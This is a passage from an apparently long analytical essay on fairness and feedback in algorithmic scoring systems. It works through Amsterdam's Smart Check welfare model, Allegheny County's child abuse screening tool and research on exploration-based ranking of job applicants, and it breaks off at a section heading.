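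Whether a model treats two groups equally depends on which errors one counts and what one divides them by. Lighthouse Reports published percentages for the original model that imply the following counts for every 1,000 applicants in each group:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, worth investigating | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged, not worth investigating | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, worth investigating | 261 | 243 |
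| Not flagged, not worth investigating | 393 | 226 |

Here are four ways to compare the groups using the same counts:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged (*statistical parity* requires this to be equal) | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged (*false discovery rate*) | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |
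| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged (*false positive share*) | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged anyway (*false positive rate*) | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |

Flags against Dutch applicants are wrong more often than flags against non-Dutch applicants, but among people with faultless applications, those who are not Dutch are far more likely to receive a letter from the investigators. Applicants in both groups could therefore rightly complain about the screening.

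The city can't remove the conflict by improving the model a little. Let p be the share of a group that is worth investigating, r the share of those cases that the model catches, and FDR the false discovery rate. Then the false positive rate equals

p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × r.

In these data p is about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. Even if r and the false discovery rate were the same for both groups, the false positive rate would be about 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants, simply because p is higher. (Both values of p are also far above the 7% or so of people whom the city's staff ordinarily flagged, so the table can't describe a normal month's applications.)

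Much therefore depends on whether the 47% and 60% figures are correct. Both rest on the judgment of city staff, and no calculation on the same labels could reveal errors in that judgment. Suppose investigators had been too hard on non-Dutch applicants, and 50 of the 354 flags counted as correct were actually wrongful. The false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would then be 43%, not 33%, and they would do worse than Dutch applicants on the only measure where Dutch applicants had done worse.

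The City of Amsterdam's handbook includes a decision tree for choosing a fairness measure, borrowed from the University of Chicago, which contains the question "Do you trust the labels?" The handbook tells teams that don't to look for other approaches, such as checking whether the model's decision would change if only a sensitive characteristic were different. It also says that the labels in most datasets can be trusted, which seems too relaxed for labels the city itself had called subjective.

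### Who chose the measure

The city chose the false positive share. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people and that applicants of every background should share that burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the predictions.

Besides this humane reason, there was a practical one. An office usually can't calculate the false positive rate because of selective labels, but it can calculate the false positive share from just the number of wrongful flags and the size of the group. However, the choice made the gap look smaller. Non-Dutch applicants did 29% worse than Dutch ones on the city's measure and 70% worse on the false positive rate, which is arguably the figure an honest applicant would care about most.

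The handbook advises teams to define fairness at a meeting with data scientists, decision makers and a representative sample of the people the model may affect. It appeared in May 2022, two months after the Participation Council told the city to stop. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city chose the fairness measure, and its account mentions no role for recipients in that choice. Recipients might have chosen the same measure, but they might also have asked about groups that the city didn't check, such as parents.

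### Correcting the model by reweighting

The team knew that the project would end if they could not correct the bias. They used *reweighting*, a method that makes some training examples count for more than others. For example, the city might have 100 files from Western applicants, 40 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 from non-Western applicants, 60 of them so labelled. In a simple version of the method, each "worth investigating" file gets a weight of 1.25 if the applicant is Western and 0.83 if not. The other files get a weight of 0.83 for Western applicants and 1.25 for non-Western ones. After weighting, "worth investigating" files make up half of each group's total, and a model trained on them is less likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as warning signs. The city adjusted its weights in these directions.

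The reweighting worked by the city's measure. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. De Koning, who joined afterward, took the result as permission to continue.

The improvement made other disparities worse. The gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. This is to be expected, because a model that flags foreign applicants less readily flags only the more clear-cut cases among them, while its flags against Dutch applicants become less reliable. Full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and that difference widened. The city tried to correct only the biases concerning nationality.

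Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city informally, also wrote to officials to point out that equal treatment of migrants on average does not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that bias is harder to detect in smaller groups. He thought the whole project was a bad idea, but that the city had carried it out conscientiously.

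Reweighting also kept the investigators' findings as the source of the labels. It corrected a pattern in those findings without establishing how much of the pattern the investigators themselves had caused. Nobody asked applicants how a needless investigation had affected them.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

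The sources disagree about when the pilot ran. According to the Pulitzer Center, officials had set March as the starting date. Openresearch.amsterdam puts the pilot between April and August, and Lighthouse Reports between June and August. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a national list of government algorithms, gives April to July but also an end date of September. City council members learned of the project only in March. Council member Elisabeth IJmker of the Green Party felt that the council was "being informed" and had no vote.

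The sources also describe the set-up differently. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left the city with nothing to compare it against. According to the register, an enforcement employee checked each flag before anyone investigated, a second employee investigated, and a third, from the income department, made the final decision. Staff could also refer an application that the model had not flagged. These checks give applicants some protection from the model's mistakes, but an employee who sees only flagged applications can't provide an independent comparison.

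Accounts conflict on whether the model was better than the old process. The journalists found that it flagged more people and was no better at identifying those who warranted investigation. Openresearch.amsterdam, citing the city's final evaluation, reports that the model seemed to perform better and produced fewer wrongful flags. These accounts can hardly both be right, because flagging more people with the same accuracy produces more wrongful flags. If caseworkers sent 70 of 1,000 applicants to an investigator and half had done nothing wrong, there would be 35 wrongful flags. A model that sent 100 and was right equally often would produce 50.

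In its register entry, the city also claims that the model performs better than its staff, but the entry describes the pilot as still under way, so the claim presumably rests on the earlier internal tests. The journalists' finding is more specific and comes from the pilot itself. Still, if the model had replaced the caseworkers, the journalists must have compared it with the caseworkers' record from an earlier period, when the applications may have been different. The best reading is that the city was responsible for showing an improvement and did not do so in the pilot.

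Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, and a rough calculation supports this. More than half of the training files were worth investigating. If the share was half in training but 7% among real applications, and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would need correcting. Multiplying its odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27 to 1, by 0.07/0.93 gives about 0.096 to 1, or a chance of roughly 9%. This is about the threshold of the invented office that counted only its own staff time. The figure is only illustrative because the true share of errors is unknown. But the city may have been sending people to investigators on slight suspicion, using a cut-off that looks like "more likely than not" and that it could easily have raised.

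The bias was harder to explain because it had changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than foreigners. Caseworkers had shown the same pattern in the city's earlier tests. Lighthouse Reports also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged, which the city had not looked at.

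The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the applicants in 2023 may have differed from those in the training files. Some of the reversal could also be chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged one applicant in ten, a gap of 22% would mean that it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. A difference at least that large would occur about one time in five even if the model treated both sexes alike. Chance would be a less plausible explanation if the share of wrongful flags were larger. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the city's own bias analysis was inconclusive, which could easily happen with a pilot of this size.

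### The cancellation and the team's defence

In early November 2023 de Zwart formally recommended that the city end the project. Late that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later explained that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with an enormous bias, and that political parties would have been right to criticise him for it. After a technical session in March 2024, the council agreed on 17 April not to extend or develop Smart Check further, though Lighthouse Reports, in *The Limits of Ethical AI*, dates the final shelving to autumn 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalls discussing with a colleague how else the city could have spent the money, for example by hiring staff to contact residents personally.

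The team had wanted perhaps another twelve months. De Koning conceded that the city could not rule out that the model was discriminating, but he and others saw this as a reason to keep refining it. They had built a model that people could inspect and had tested it before relying on it, and through that testing the city found the problem after 1,600 applications.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, argues that stopping the model returned the screening to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. He calls this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why anyone should hold a model to a higher standard than the people it replaces, when nobody had tried to correct those people systematically.

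Berkers's point is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks cancelling Smart Check made the process fair. Van der Vliet doesn't think it did. When asked about discrimination by caseworkers, she said the council had always maintained that it existed. But Berkers's point favours the model only if the model was better than the caseworkers, and in the pilot it seems to have shared their biases without clearly finding more errors. A model's bias is easier to measure and adjust, though. The project's most useful result may be that the city learned about its caseworkers' bias, which it did only because it needed something to compare Smart Check with.

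De Zwart asked why the city did not instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. A mistake by such a model might mean an unnecessary letter, a much smaller burden than an investigation. Van der Vliet and other advocates likewise thought the city was working on the wrong problem. They were more concerned about benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the duty to document every change in circumstances, and the distrust recipients faced.

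### What the council's advice changed

The city stopped twenty months after the Participation Council had told it to. Openresearch.amsterdam comes close to connecting the two events when it calls citizen participation crucial to the model's development and notes that the politicians' final concerns reflected those of the council.

The order of events suggests that the council's advice had a smaller effect. After receiving it, the city tested the model, reweighted it and used it on real applicants. Groot Wassink stopped it only after the pilot produced new signs of bias, which he gave as his reason. He would have faced much the same results without the council's letter. If the pilot had shown no signs of bias, the officials would probably have continued, since de Koning had treated the earlier clean result as a reason to do so. The council's most basic objection, that scoring every applicant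 was disproportionate however fair the model, would have applied equally to a successful pilot.

The letter may have helped indirectly by putting an objection from recipients on record, which could have made a biased model harder to defend. De Zwart was also pressing similar concerns shortly before the cancellation. But Groot Wassink spoke of criticism from political parties, and no published account shows that the letter influenced his decision.

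We can be more confident that the council got the variables removed, because both the journalists and the city's platform credit it with this. It is unclear how the change affected applicants. Nobody has published a comparison of the model with and without age, and the version the city tested two months after the letter was still heavily biased against migrants. The council changed which variables the model used, but the city still chose the labels, the threshold and the fairness measure.

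### After Smart Check

The Participation Council was discontinued as of 2024, according to Openresearch.amsterdam, which lists no successor. It is therefore unclear whether recipients now have a comparable body to review a system like Smart Check.

The city still supports using algorithms for some purposes. In October 2023, a few weeks before the cancellation, the City of Amsterdam (2023) wrote that giving them up entirely was neither possible nor desirable, and mentioned the cars that scan for unpaid parking. But in March 2025 Bodaar said that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

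In a later policy document, the City of Amsterdam promised to distinguish more sharply between deliberate abuse and unwitting mistakes when it enforces the rules. If investigators' records reflected that distinction, they would be better labels than the ones Smart Check had. The same document describes a procedure that automatically pays a flat sum in compensation to certain residents on supplementary welfare, so the city uses automation to pay people as well as to check on them.

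The city has made less progress on examining bias among caseworkers. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. After an anonymous message alleged racism within the welfare department, the city also appointed an independent outside committee to examine documents and interview staff. The city's executive wrote in a letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, that it did not yet know whether the allegation was true.

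## Scoring families for child abuse investigations in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has scored families since August 2016, whereas Amsterdam gave up Smart Check after one pilot. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) helps staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *AI Mismatches* (2025) points out that a false alarm can unjustly separate a family, while a missed case can end in a child's death.

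### What the score predicts

Pennsylvania law obliges the county to investigate allegations such as physical or sexual abuse. The other allegations, roughly four in five, concern matters like neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, and the county can choose whether to investigate them. A call screener gathers the details and runs the tool, which gives every child in the household a score from 1 to 20. The screener sees the highest score, and a supervisor decides whether to send an investigator. Investigators and courts do not see the score. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the tool's first version drew on 21 sources of records, including child protection, publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, and jail bookings.

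The first version estimated the probability that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the probability that somebody would report the child again within two years if it did not. The second version, which replaced it in late 2018, kept only the foster care prediction. The county had found that the score for repeat reports was less closely tied to serious abuse, and that screeners often did not think calls that scored high on it deserved investigation. The county also expected that score to overrepresent Black children, because initial reports were the most racially lopsided step in the process.

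In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) confirms that later versions predict only removal, and it shows scores from a third version. It also describes two defaults that supervisors can override. A score of 18 to 20 leads to an investigation if any child is under 16, and a score of 1 to 12 leads to none if every child is at least seven. In the second version, the low-risk default covered only scores below 11 in households where every child was at least 12, so it now covers more families.

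In late October 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page described the tool as in use and the score as an estimate of "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". An older version of the page referred to the likelihood of "future involvement in child welfare". Unless the county has changed what the score predicts without announcing it, the older wording is more accurate.

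The difference between removal and abuse matters because the agency decides whether to seek removal, which a judge must approve. Suppose two children each face a 10% chance of serious abuse. The agency knows the first child's family well because the mother went through public drug treatment. If there were serious abuse, the agency would discover it and remove the child 80% of the time. If there weren't, it would mistakenly remove the child 3% of the time. For the second child, whose parents pay for private treatment, the figures are 40% and 1%. The first child's chance of removal is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.03, or 10.7%, and the second child's is 4.9%. An accurate model of removal would rate the first child more than twice as risky, though both face the same chance of serious abuse.

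The county anticipated this objection and answered that a judge decides on removal, and that the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers, so the target is "reasonably independent" of the agency. A hearing does check individual removals. But the judge rules only on cases that the agency brings, and never hears about the second family if nobody investigates it, which is another instance of selective labels.

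Hospital records give the county better support. Among children who received a placement score of 20 from the tool's first version, the rate of hospital visits for suicide or self-inflicted injury was 0.65%, compared with 0.03% among those who scored 1. The score therefore reflects both real danger and the agency's habits, in unknown proportions.

Critics also object to the data the tool uses. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) relays the concern that appearing in public service records may mostly show that a family is poor. It also mentions reported legal scrutiny of the tool's use of disability data. The developers chose variables using a threshold they called "rather arbitrary". *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit on the website of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), notes that this threshold could have determined whether a family's history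 of benefits or mental illness affected its chance of an investigation. The county answers that receiving benefits lowered the score for 45% of families. The second version dropped benefits data and most behavioural health records, but for a technical reason: the data had changed too much since the county built the first model.

### Who the county consulted

The county held six meetings about the project. At three early ones, it collected feedback from outside stakeholders and funders. The other three were open to the community, and the county invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the ACLU. It says this feedback influenced the project throughout, but gives no example.

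Pandey and Saxena read 22 public documents on three American systems, eight of them about the AFST. The county's process evaluation lists the stakeholders as county staff and managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents mentions families as participants. According to the process evaluation, people at the meetings discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters explained that it used only data the county already owned.

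A parent may well have attended an open meeting or spoken through an advocacy group, but the documents do not record what any such parent said. The screeners' influence is much easier to trace. The county had originally decided to leave out the current allegation, but the second version takes it into account because screeners asked for it. Their doubts also helped end the re-referral score. The county does not credit parents with any comparable change.

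Before the launch, two ethicists, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, reviewed the tool for the county and approved it. They argued that any method of screening will wrongly stigmatise some families, so the county should ask whether the tool does this less than existing practice. They found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate instrument, in a passage that Pandey and Saxena quote.

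Comparing the tool with existing practice is reasonable, and that practice looked poor. Staff had been investigating 48% of the reports that the model rated lowest, only 1% of which led to a placement, and had been screening out one in four of the children it rated highest. However, accuracy matters only if the tool predicts the right thing. Pandey and Saxena note that the review does not address whether signs of poverty should count as signs of danger to a child.

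### What parents said when researchers asked

For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues did ask families for their views. They held workshops in the United States in 2018, when the AFST had been running for about two years. Their team included Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the tool's development, and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who worked on it with her. According to Toi Āria, a project partner, the 83 participants included families in the child welfare system, agency employees and service providers. Much of the participants' discomfort with algorithms came from distrust of the existing system, and the researchers suggested more transparency and better communication.

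Slides on the workshops suggest that communication may not help much, because an offer of help might become less welcome as the agency explains its reasons more openly. Chouldechova (2020), in *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, reports that participants approved of offering young mothers support such as home visits. But they saw telling a mother that women like her had a one-in-five chance of losing their child as a threat, and a bigger threat if the figure was four in five. They wholly opposed any mention of a statistical tool.

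Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, worked independently of any agency and asked whether such tools should exist. They held seven online workshops with 35 people. Fourteen were parents with experience of the system, and most of the others worked in child welfare or a related profession. Some had both kinds of experience. Most participants were Black or Latina women in New York or California. The researchers found many of them through an organisation that trains parents as advocates, so the group was probably more critical than parents in general. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current risk models would improve outcomes and 5 agreed. One person trusted child protection agencies to make unbiased decisions, and 26 did not.

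Some of this distrust came from experience. One mother had called a domestic violence hotline, and the agency investigated her and took her child. Another parent described a visit in which staff strip-searched the parent's child and went through the cabinets. A former foster child who now runs a private agency objected to using past cases as a risk factor. She argued that if a family has had six cases, the system has failed to help it six times.

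Participants wanted researchers to use the data to evaluate caseworkers, foster homes and the people who report families. They also asked for software that would tell teachers and doctors when not to make a report, a ban on demographic variables and postal codes, and more say for families over policy and technology. Many would rather the county gave families the money it spends on models, and some wanted to abolish the child welfare system.

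They disagreed about using models to offer help. Some liked the idea, but others feared that each new service would bring another person required to report them. Allegheny County already has such a model, Hello Baby, which identifies families with newborns who might benefit most from support. *AI Mismatches* considers it less risky than the AFST because it needs only moderate accuracy to be useful. A few participants also defended risk models as a way to reduce individual workers' bias while larger reforms were under way.

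In its 2024 review, the county replies that these concerns "did not appear justified". It notes that participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps, and that some of their complaints were about child welfare in general. Both points are fair, and people in New York and California can't represent people in Pittsburgh. But evidence of a smaller racial gap does not address demands for money for families or for a say in whether the county uses a model.

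### When screeners correct the score

The operator may protect families from a tool's faults even if they have no say in its design. Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the screeners' decisions from 2016 to 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child whom the tool rated high risk. That policy would have led to investigations of 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The screeners, who could see the scores, investigated 61.8% of Black children and 52.8% of white children, a gap of 9 points. According to Pandey and Saxena's summary, the screeners reduced the gap by looking at a family's whole situation and allowing for the tool's limitations.

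The county then told the researchers that they should have used different data, and supplied it. They repeated their calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022):

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
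| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Every child rated high risk | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding still holds, since the screeners' gap is still far smaller than the tool's. But families never faced the tool's 17.9-point gap, because the county never let the tool decide alone. The screeners prevented the tool from widening the gap that families did face, which was 7.8 points before the tool was introduced and 7.1 points after.

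The tool's gap also depends on the cut-off. If the county had investigated only the children in the highest category, the gap would have been 11.7 points (32.5% against 20.8%). A smaller gap does not prove that the screeners chose the right families. The tool was 4.5 points more accurate than the screeners in the first analysis but 2 points less accurate in the second, so the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about accuracy. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, because the tool predicts removal over two years and the screeners were judging something else. *AI Mismatches* notes that workers concentrate on the child's immediate safety.

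Other evidence also suggests that screeners use their own judgment. During the tool's first year, a fault caused it to show them some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they hadn't seen, more closely than the incorrect ones on their screens. Supervisors also overruled more than a third of the investigations that the tool's first version labelled "mandatory".

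Still, families cannot rely on this protection. In interviews summarised in the county's 2024 review, some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. In 2019 the county was considering "a stronger approach" to get screeners to agree more often with very high and very low scores. Parents cannot choose the screener or find out whether the screener questioned the score.

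### The county's evaluations

The county hired Stanford University to evaluate the tool twice. The first study, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), compared about 31,000 children from before the launch with 34,000 from after it. The overall rate of investigation did not rise significantly. A larger proportion of the investigated children turned out to need services or were reported again within 60 days, which suggests that screeners were choosing cases better. On another measure, accuracy may have fallen slightly. The evaluators found no sign that individual screeners had become more consistent, but they could have detected only a very large change.

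The second study appears in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024). After the tool's launch, staff investigated low-scoring children less often and high-scoring children more often. Removals in the following six months fell significantly. They fell less, and not significantly, among the reports that the county must investigate anyway, where the tool plays no part. The later period included the pandemic and several policy changes, so the tool may not explain all of the effects. The outcome measures are also a problem, because removals and repeat reports are the same kind of event that the tool was originally built to predict. A fall in removals may mean that children are safer, or just that the agency has become more reluctant to remove them.

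*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Rittenhouse, 2023) provides the county's strongest evidence on race. It compares reports that the tool could affect with reports that it could not. It estimates that the tool cut the Black-white gap in investigations from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points among the highest-risk reports, and the gap in removals among investigated children from 4.3 to 1.2 points. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool and still work with the county, as they disclose, though nobody commissioned this analysis. Stanford's second evaluation found that the investigation gap shrank by 32%, but the county's summary does not mark that result as statistically significant.

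These improvements are much larger than the change from 7.8 to 7.1 points in Cheng and colleagues' corrected data. Both results could be right, because the corrected data end before the second version of the tool came into use.

### A trial with hospital records

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a similar tool in Colorado against an outcome the agency does not control. Teams of about five workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports to investigate. Vaithianathan's group built the model, which predicted removal within two years, mainly from the family's history with the agency, and did not use the current allegation. For 17 months, the software randomly showed the scores for some households and withheld them for others. Grimon and Mills then looked up the 4,681 children in the state's hospital records.

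When teams had access to the score, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 34 fewer per 1,000 children. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 15 (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to abuse and neglect was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). All six components were lower, though none of the individual differences was significant at the 5% level. This is moderately good evidence of a benefit, and better than any before-and-after comparison can provide.

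The teams shifted investigations towards children who were coming to harm, without investigating more families overall or investigating high-scoring children more often. Their notes suggest that, with the family's history already summarised, they paid more attention to what had changed at home. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the score would have done alone.

The evidence on race is weaker. Without the tool, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and with it the rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. The county's 2024 summary of the Stanford evaluation cites a statistically significant 56% reduction in hospitalisation disparities, which comes from an early version of the trial's results. Grimon and Mills have since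 found a software error in a test of the differences between groups, and now report that the reductions in these health disparities are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Whether children can benefit without feedback from families

The Colorado trial suggests that a scoring tool can help protect children even without their families' input into its design. Grimon and Mills write that the developers agreed on the variables with local agencies and designed the tool around workers' needs, and they mention no role for families. The children still seem to have been harmed less. Hospital records provided some of the information that feedback might have, because they included injuries to children who were too young or too frightened to complain.

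Hospital records cover only what brings a child to hospital. The trial did not measure the fear that a needless visit causes, or whether parents stopped asking for help. It was also too small to detect even a large change in removals, so it can't show whether the tool kept more families together. Someone would have to ask the families to learn about all of these effects.

The result may not carry over to Allegheny County either. The Colorado county is 92% white, its workers decide in groups, and its tool has no default that sends high-scoring families to an investigator. Allegheny's tool also uses jail records.

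### When parents and children disagree

A county that asks families has to decide who speaks for them. In the invented child welfare case, the mother and her teenage son could have very different thresholds under the formula from the benefits office, c/(b + c). If she puts the benefit of a justified investigation (b) at 2 and the harm of a wrongful one (c) at 4, her threshold is 67%. If he puts b at 10 and c at 2, his is 17%. Both could be answering honestly, and a county that heard only the mother would not investigate in many cases where her son wanted help.

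Researchers have so far heard mostly from adults. Stapleton and colleagues excluded anyone under 18, and their participants included one former foster youth and one adoptee. They acknowledge that such people may have different views from parents. By contrast, in *Which Humans?*, Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025) call for involving caseworkers, foster youth and foster families, but their list omits the parents under investigation.

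Former foster youth can say what removal was like and whether it came too late or should never have happened. However, they don't represent the children whom an agency wrongly left at home, some of whom may be hard to find even as adults. Grimon and Mills note that families often never learn of a report if the agency decides not to investigate.

Much of what parents ask for, such as checks on foster homes, an end to degrading searches and help with childcare, would probably be good for children too. Parents' and children's interests conflict most over the cut-off score for investigations, especially when the parent who objects to an investigation is the one harming the child. Like benefit applicants, parents should give evidence about the burden of investigations but not set the cut-off alone. Young people who have been through the child welfare system could give evidence about what happens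 when nobody investigates.

The courts already treat the child as a separate party with a lawyer. While developing the tool, the county shared updates with a Children's Cabinet and an advisory board on children, youth and families, but in its account of the process it mentions nobody whose job was to speak only for the children.

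## Ranking job applicants

An employer that turns down a good applicant almost never learns of its mistake. The applicant takes a job elsewhere or keeps looking, and the employer's records show only a rejection. Allegheny County, by contrast, sometimes learns that it should have investigated a family, because somebody reports the family again or a child is admitted to hospital.

Employers mostly use ranking systems at the first stage, to choose whom to interview. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) cites a survey in which the average corporate vacancy drew 200 applications, and a study in which recruiters for software jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on a résumé. Even at that speed, reading the applications for one vacancy takes about an hour and three quarters, which helps explain why employers want software to rank them.

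### Where the labels come from

The most common feedback is the record of whom recruiters chose to interview. Software can also log which profiles a recruiter opens, saves or rates, and treat each as a sign of approval. Job offers, performance reviews and promotions provide later feedback. Recruiters and managers supply nearly all of this feedback. Almost the only judgment applicants contribute is whether to accept an offer.

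Recruiters' choices partly reflect their personal tastes. Li and colleagues mention an ethnographic study in which recruiters at elite firms favoured people who shared their hobbies, such as squash. They also mention an audit of a résumé-screening model, which found that the two things it favoured most were the name Jared and having played lacrosse at high school. The model had presumably found a real pattern in its data, but the pattern may reflect employers' past preferences more than applicants' ability to do the job.

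### How a good applicant disappears

Suppose 200 people apply for a job and 20 of them would get an offer if the firm interviewed them. The firm interviews ten people, only one of whom meets its standard, and hires that person. The other 19 are among the 190 people it rejected without an interview. One of the 19 is a theatre graduate whose résumé looked odd to the recruiter. Because the firm didn't interview her, she has no interview result, offer or performance record.

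A developer who wants to train a model on these files must decide how to treat the 190 applicants who were not interviewed. Li and colleagues describe three options. The first is to train the model to predict the recruiter's choice, which makes the theatre graduate an example of somebody not to interview. The second is to train it to predict who gets hired and count everyone the firm did not interview as a failure, which also gives her a bad label. The third is to train only on the ten people who were interviewed. Her rejection then doesn't count against the next theatre graduate, but the model still has almost no data with which to assess that person. Li and colleagues chose the third option, and cite research suggesting that the first two tend to be more biased against racial minorities.

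Performance records provide even less data. In this example they cover one person, so a developer who relied on them would need records from many vacancies to learn anything useful.

The employer may not mind much, because it filled its one job. Only one of the 20 could have had the job anyway, but 19 of them never got to compete for it. If other employers use similar models, the theatre graduate may go through the same thing repeatedly.

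### A ranking that tries unfamiliar candidates

This is a problem of *selective labels*, and an employer can reduce it by interviewing some people it knows little about. Li and colleagues tested the idea on 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019 to a large American company that hires for consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, and about 10% of the interviews led to a hire.

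The researchers built two models. Both started from the 2,617 people the company had interviewed in 2016 and 2017, and both predicted an applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed. The first, a standard model, picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance. The second added a bonus for unfamiliarity:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × B, where B = √((x − x̄)′V⁻¹(x − x̄)).

Here x is the list of an applicant's characteristics and x̄ is the average list. V measures how much those characteristics vary among people in the training data, and it grows as the data grow. B is therefore large for an applicant unlike those people, and it shrinks as the data include more people like that applicant.

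In a made-up example, an economics graduate has a predicted chance of 12% and a B of 2 points, which gives a score of about 16. A theatre graduate has a predicted chance of 10% and a B of 5 points, so her score is about 20 and she gets the interview. If the firm interviews a few dozen theatre graduates and their B falls to 1.5 points, their score drops to about 13 unless they have done better than the model predicted.

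Li and colleagues then let both models choose from the 39,947 applications that arrived in 2018 and early 2019. Each model picked as many people as the recruiters had, and learned from new results after every 100 applications.

| | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 13.3% | 34% | unknown |
| Chosen by recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Chosen by the standard model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
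| Chosen by the exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

Both models seem to have found far more people the company would want to hire. But the standard model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those chosen, while the exploring model more than doubled it. The exploring model was not told to favour any group. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from it, it still chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had.

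The last column is an estimate, because nobody knows how the applicants whom the company never interviewed would have done. The researchers inferred it from similar people who did get interviews. If recruiters interviewed one in 20 people of a type that the model would always choose, each of those interviews counts 20 times. This goes wrong if the recruiters saw something good in that one person that the data do not show. The researchers could check for this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot hidden talent, the few people whom strict recruiters let through should have done better in interviews than those whom lenient recruiters let through. They didn't, which makes the estimates more believable.

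The company never used either model. In a live trial, the exploring model would have learned from every applicant it picked, but here it could learn only from those recruiters had also picked. Li and colleagues also point out that the gains in diversity would not last if the unfamiliar applicants turned out to be weaker, since the bonus fades.

### What exploration leaves out

Being selected for exploration in hiring is better than being selected for a random check on welfare applicants, because the person who helps the employer learn gets an interview. But the number of interviews is fixed, so another applicant loses one. The share of interviews going to Asian applicants fell from 57% under the recruiters to 43% under the exploring model. Job applicants compete with each other, so asking them how the ranking should work would not produce a single answer.

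So an employer can narrow part of the gap without asking applicants anything, by finding out which of the people it used to ignore would have passed its interviews. But this doesn't test whether the interviews are any good. At this company, the hiring team graded people on their technical skills, communication and "cultural fit", and then voted. If interviewers undervalue people who have taken five years off to raise children, a model that explores will select more of them for interviews, the interviewers will reject them, and the model will rate them as poor candidates with greater confidence. Li and colleagues accept that their measure depends on managers' discretion, and describe their result as an improvement by the firm's own standards. For a small number of people, they could also look at job ratings and promotions. Their models seemed to predict these better than a model that imitated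 recruiters, but the evidence is noisy, and managers wrote the ratings too.

Exploration also leaves applicants without an explanation, or a way to correct a mistake in their file.

### The recruiter as a safeguard

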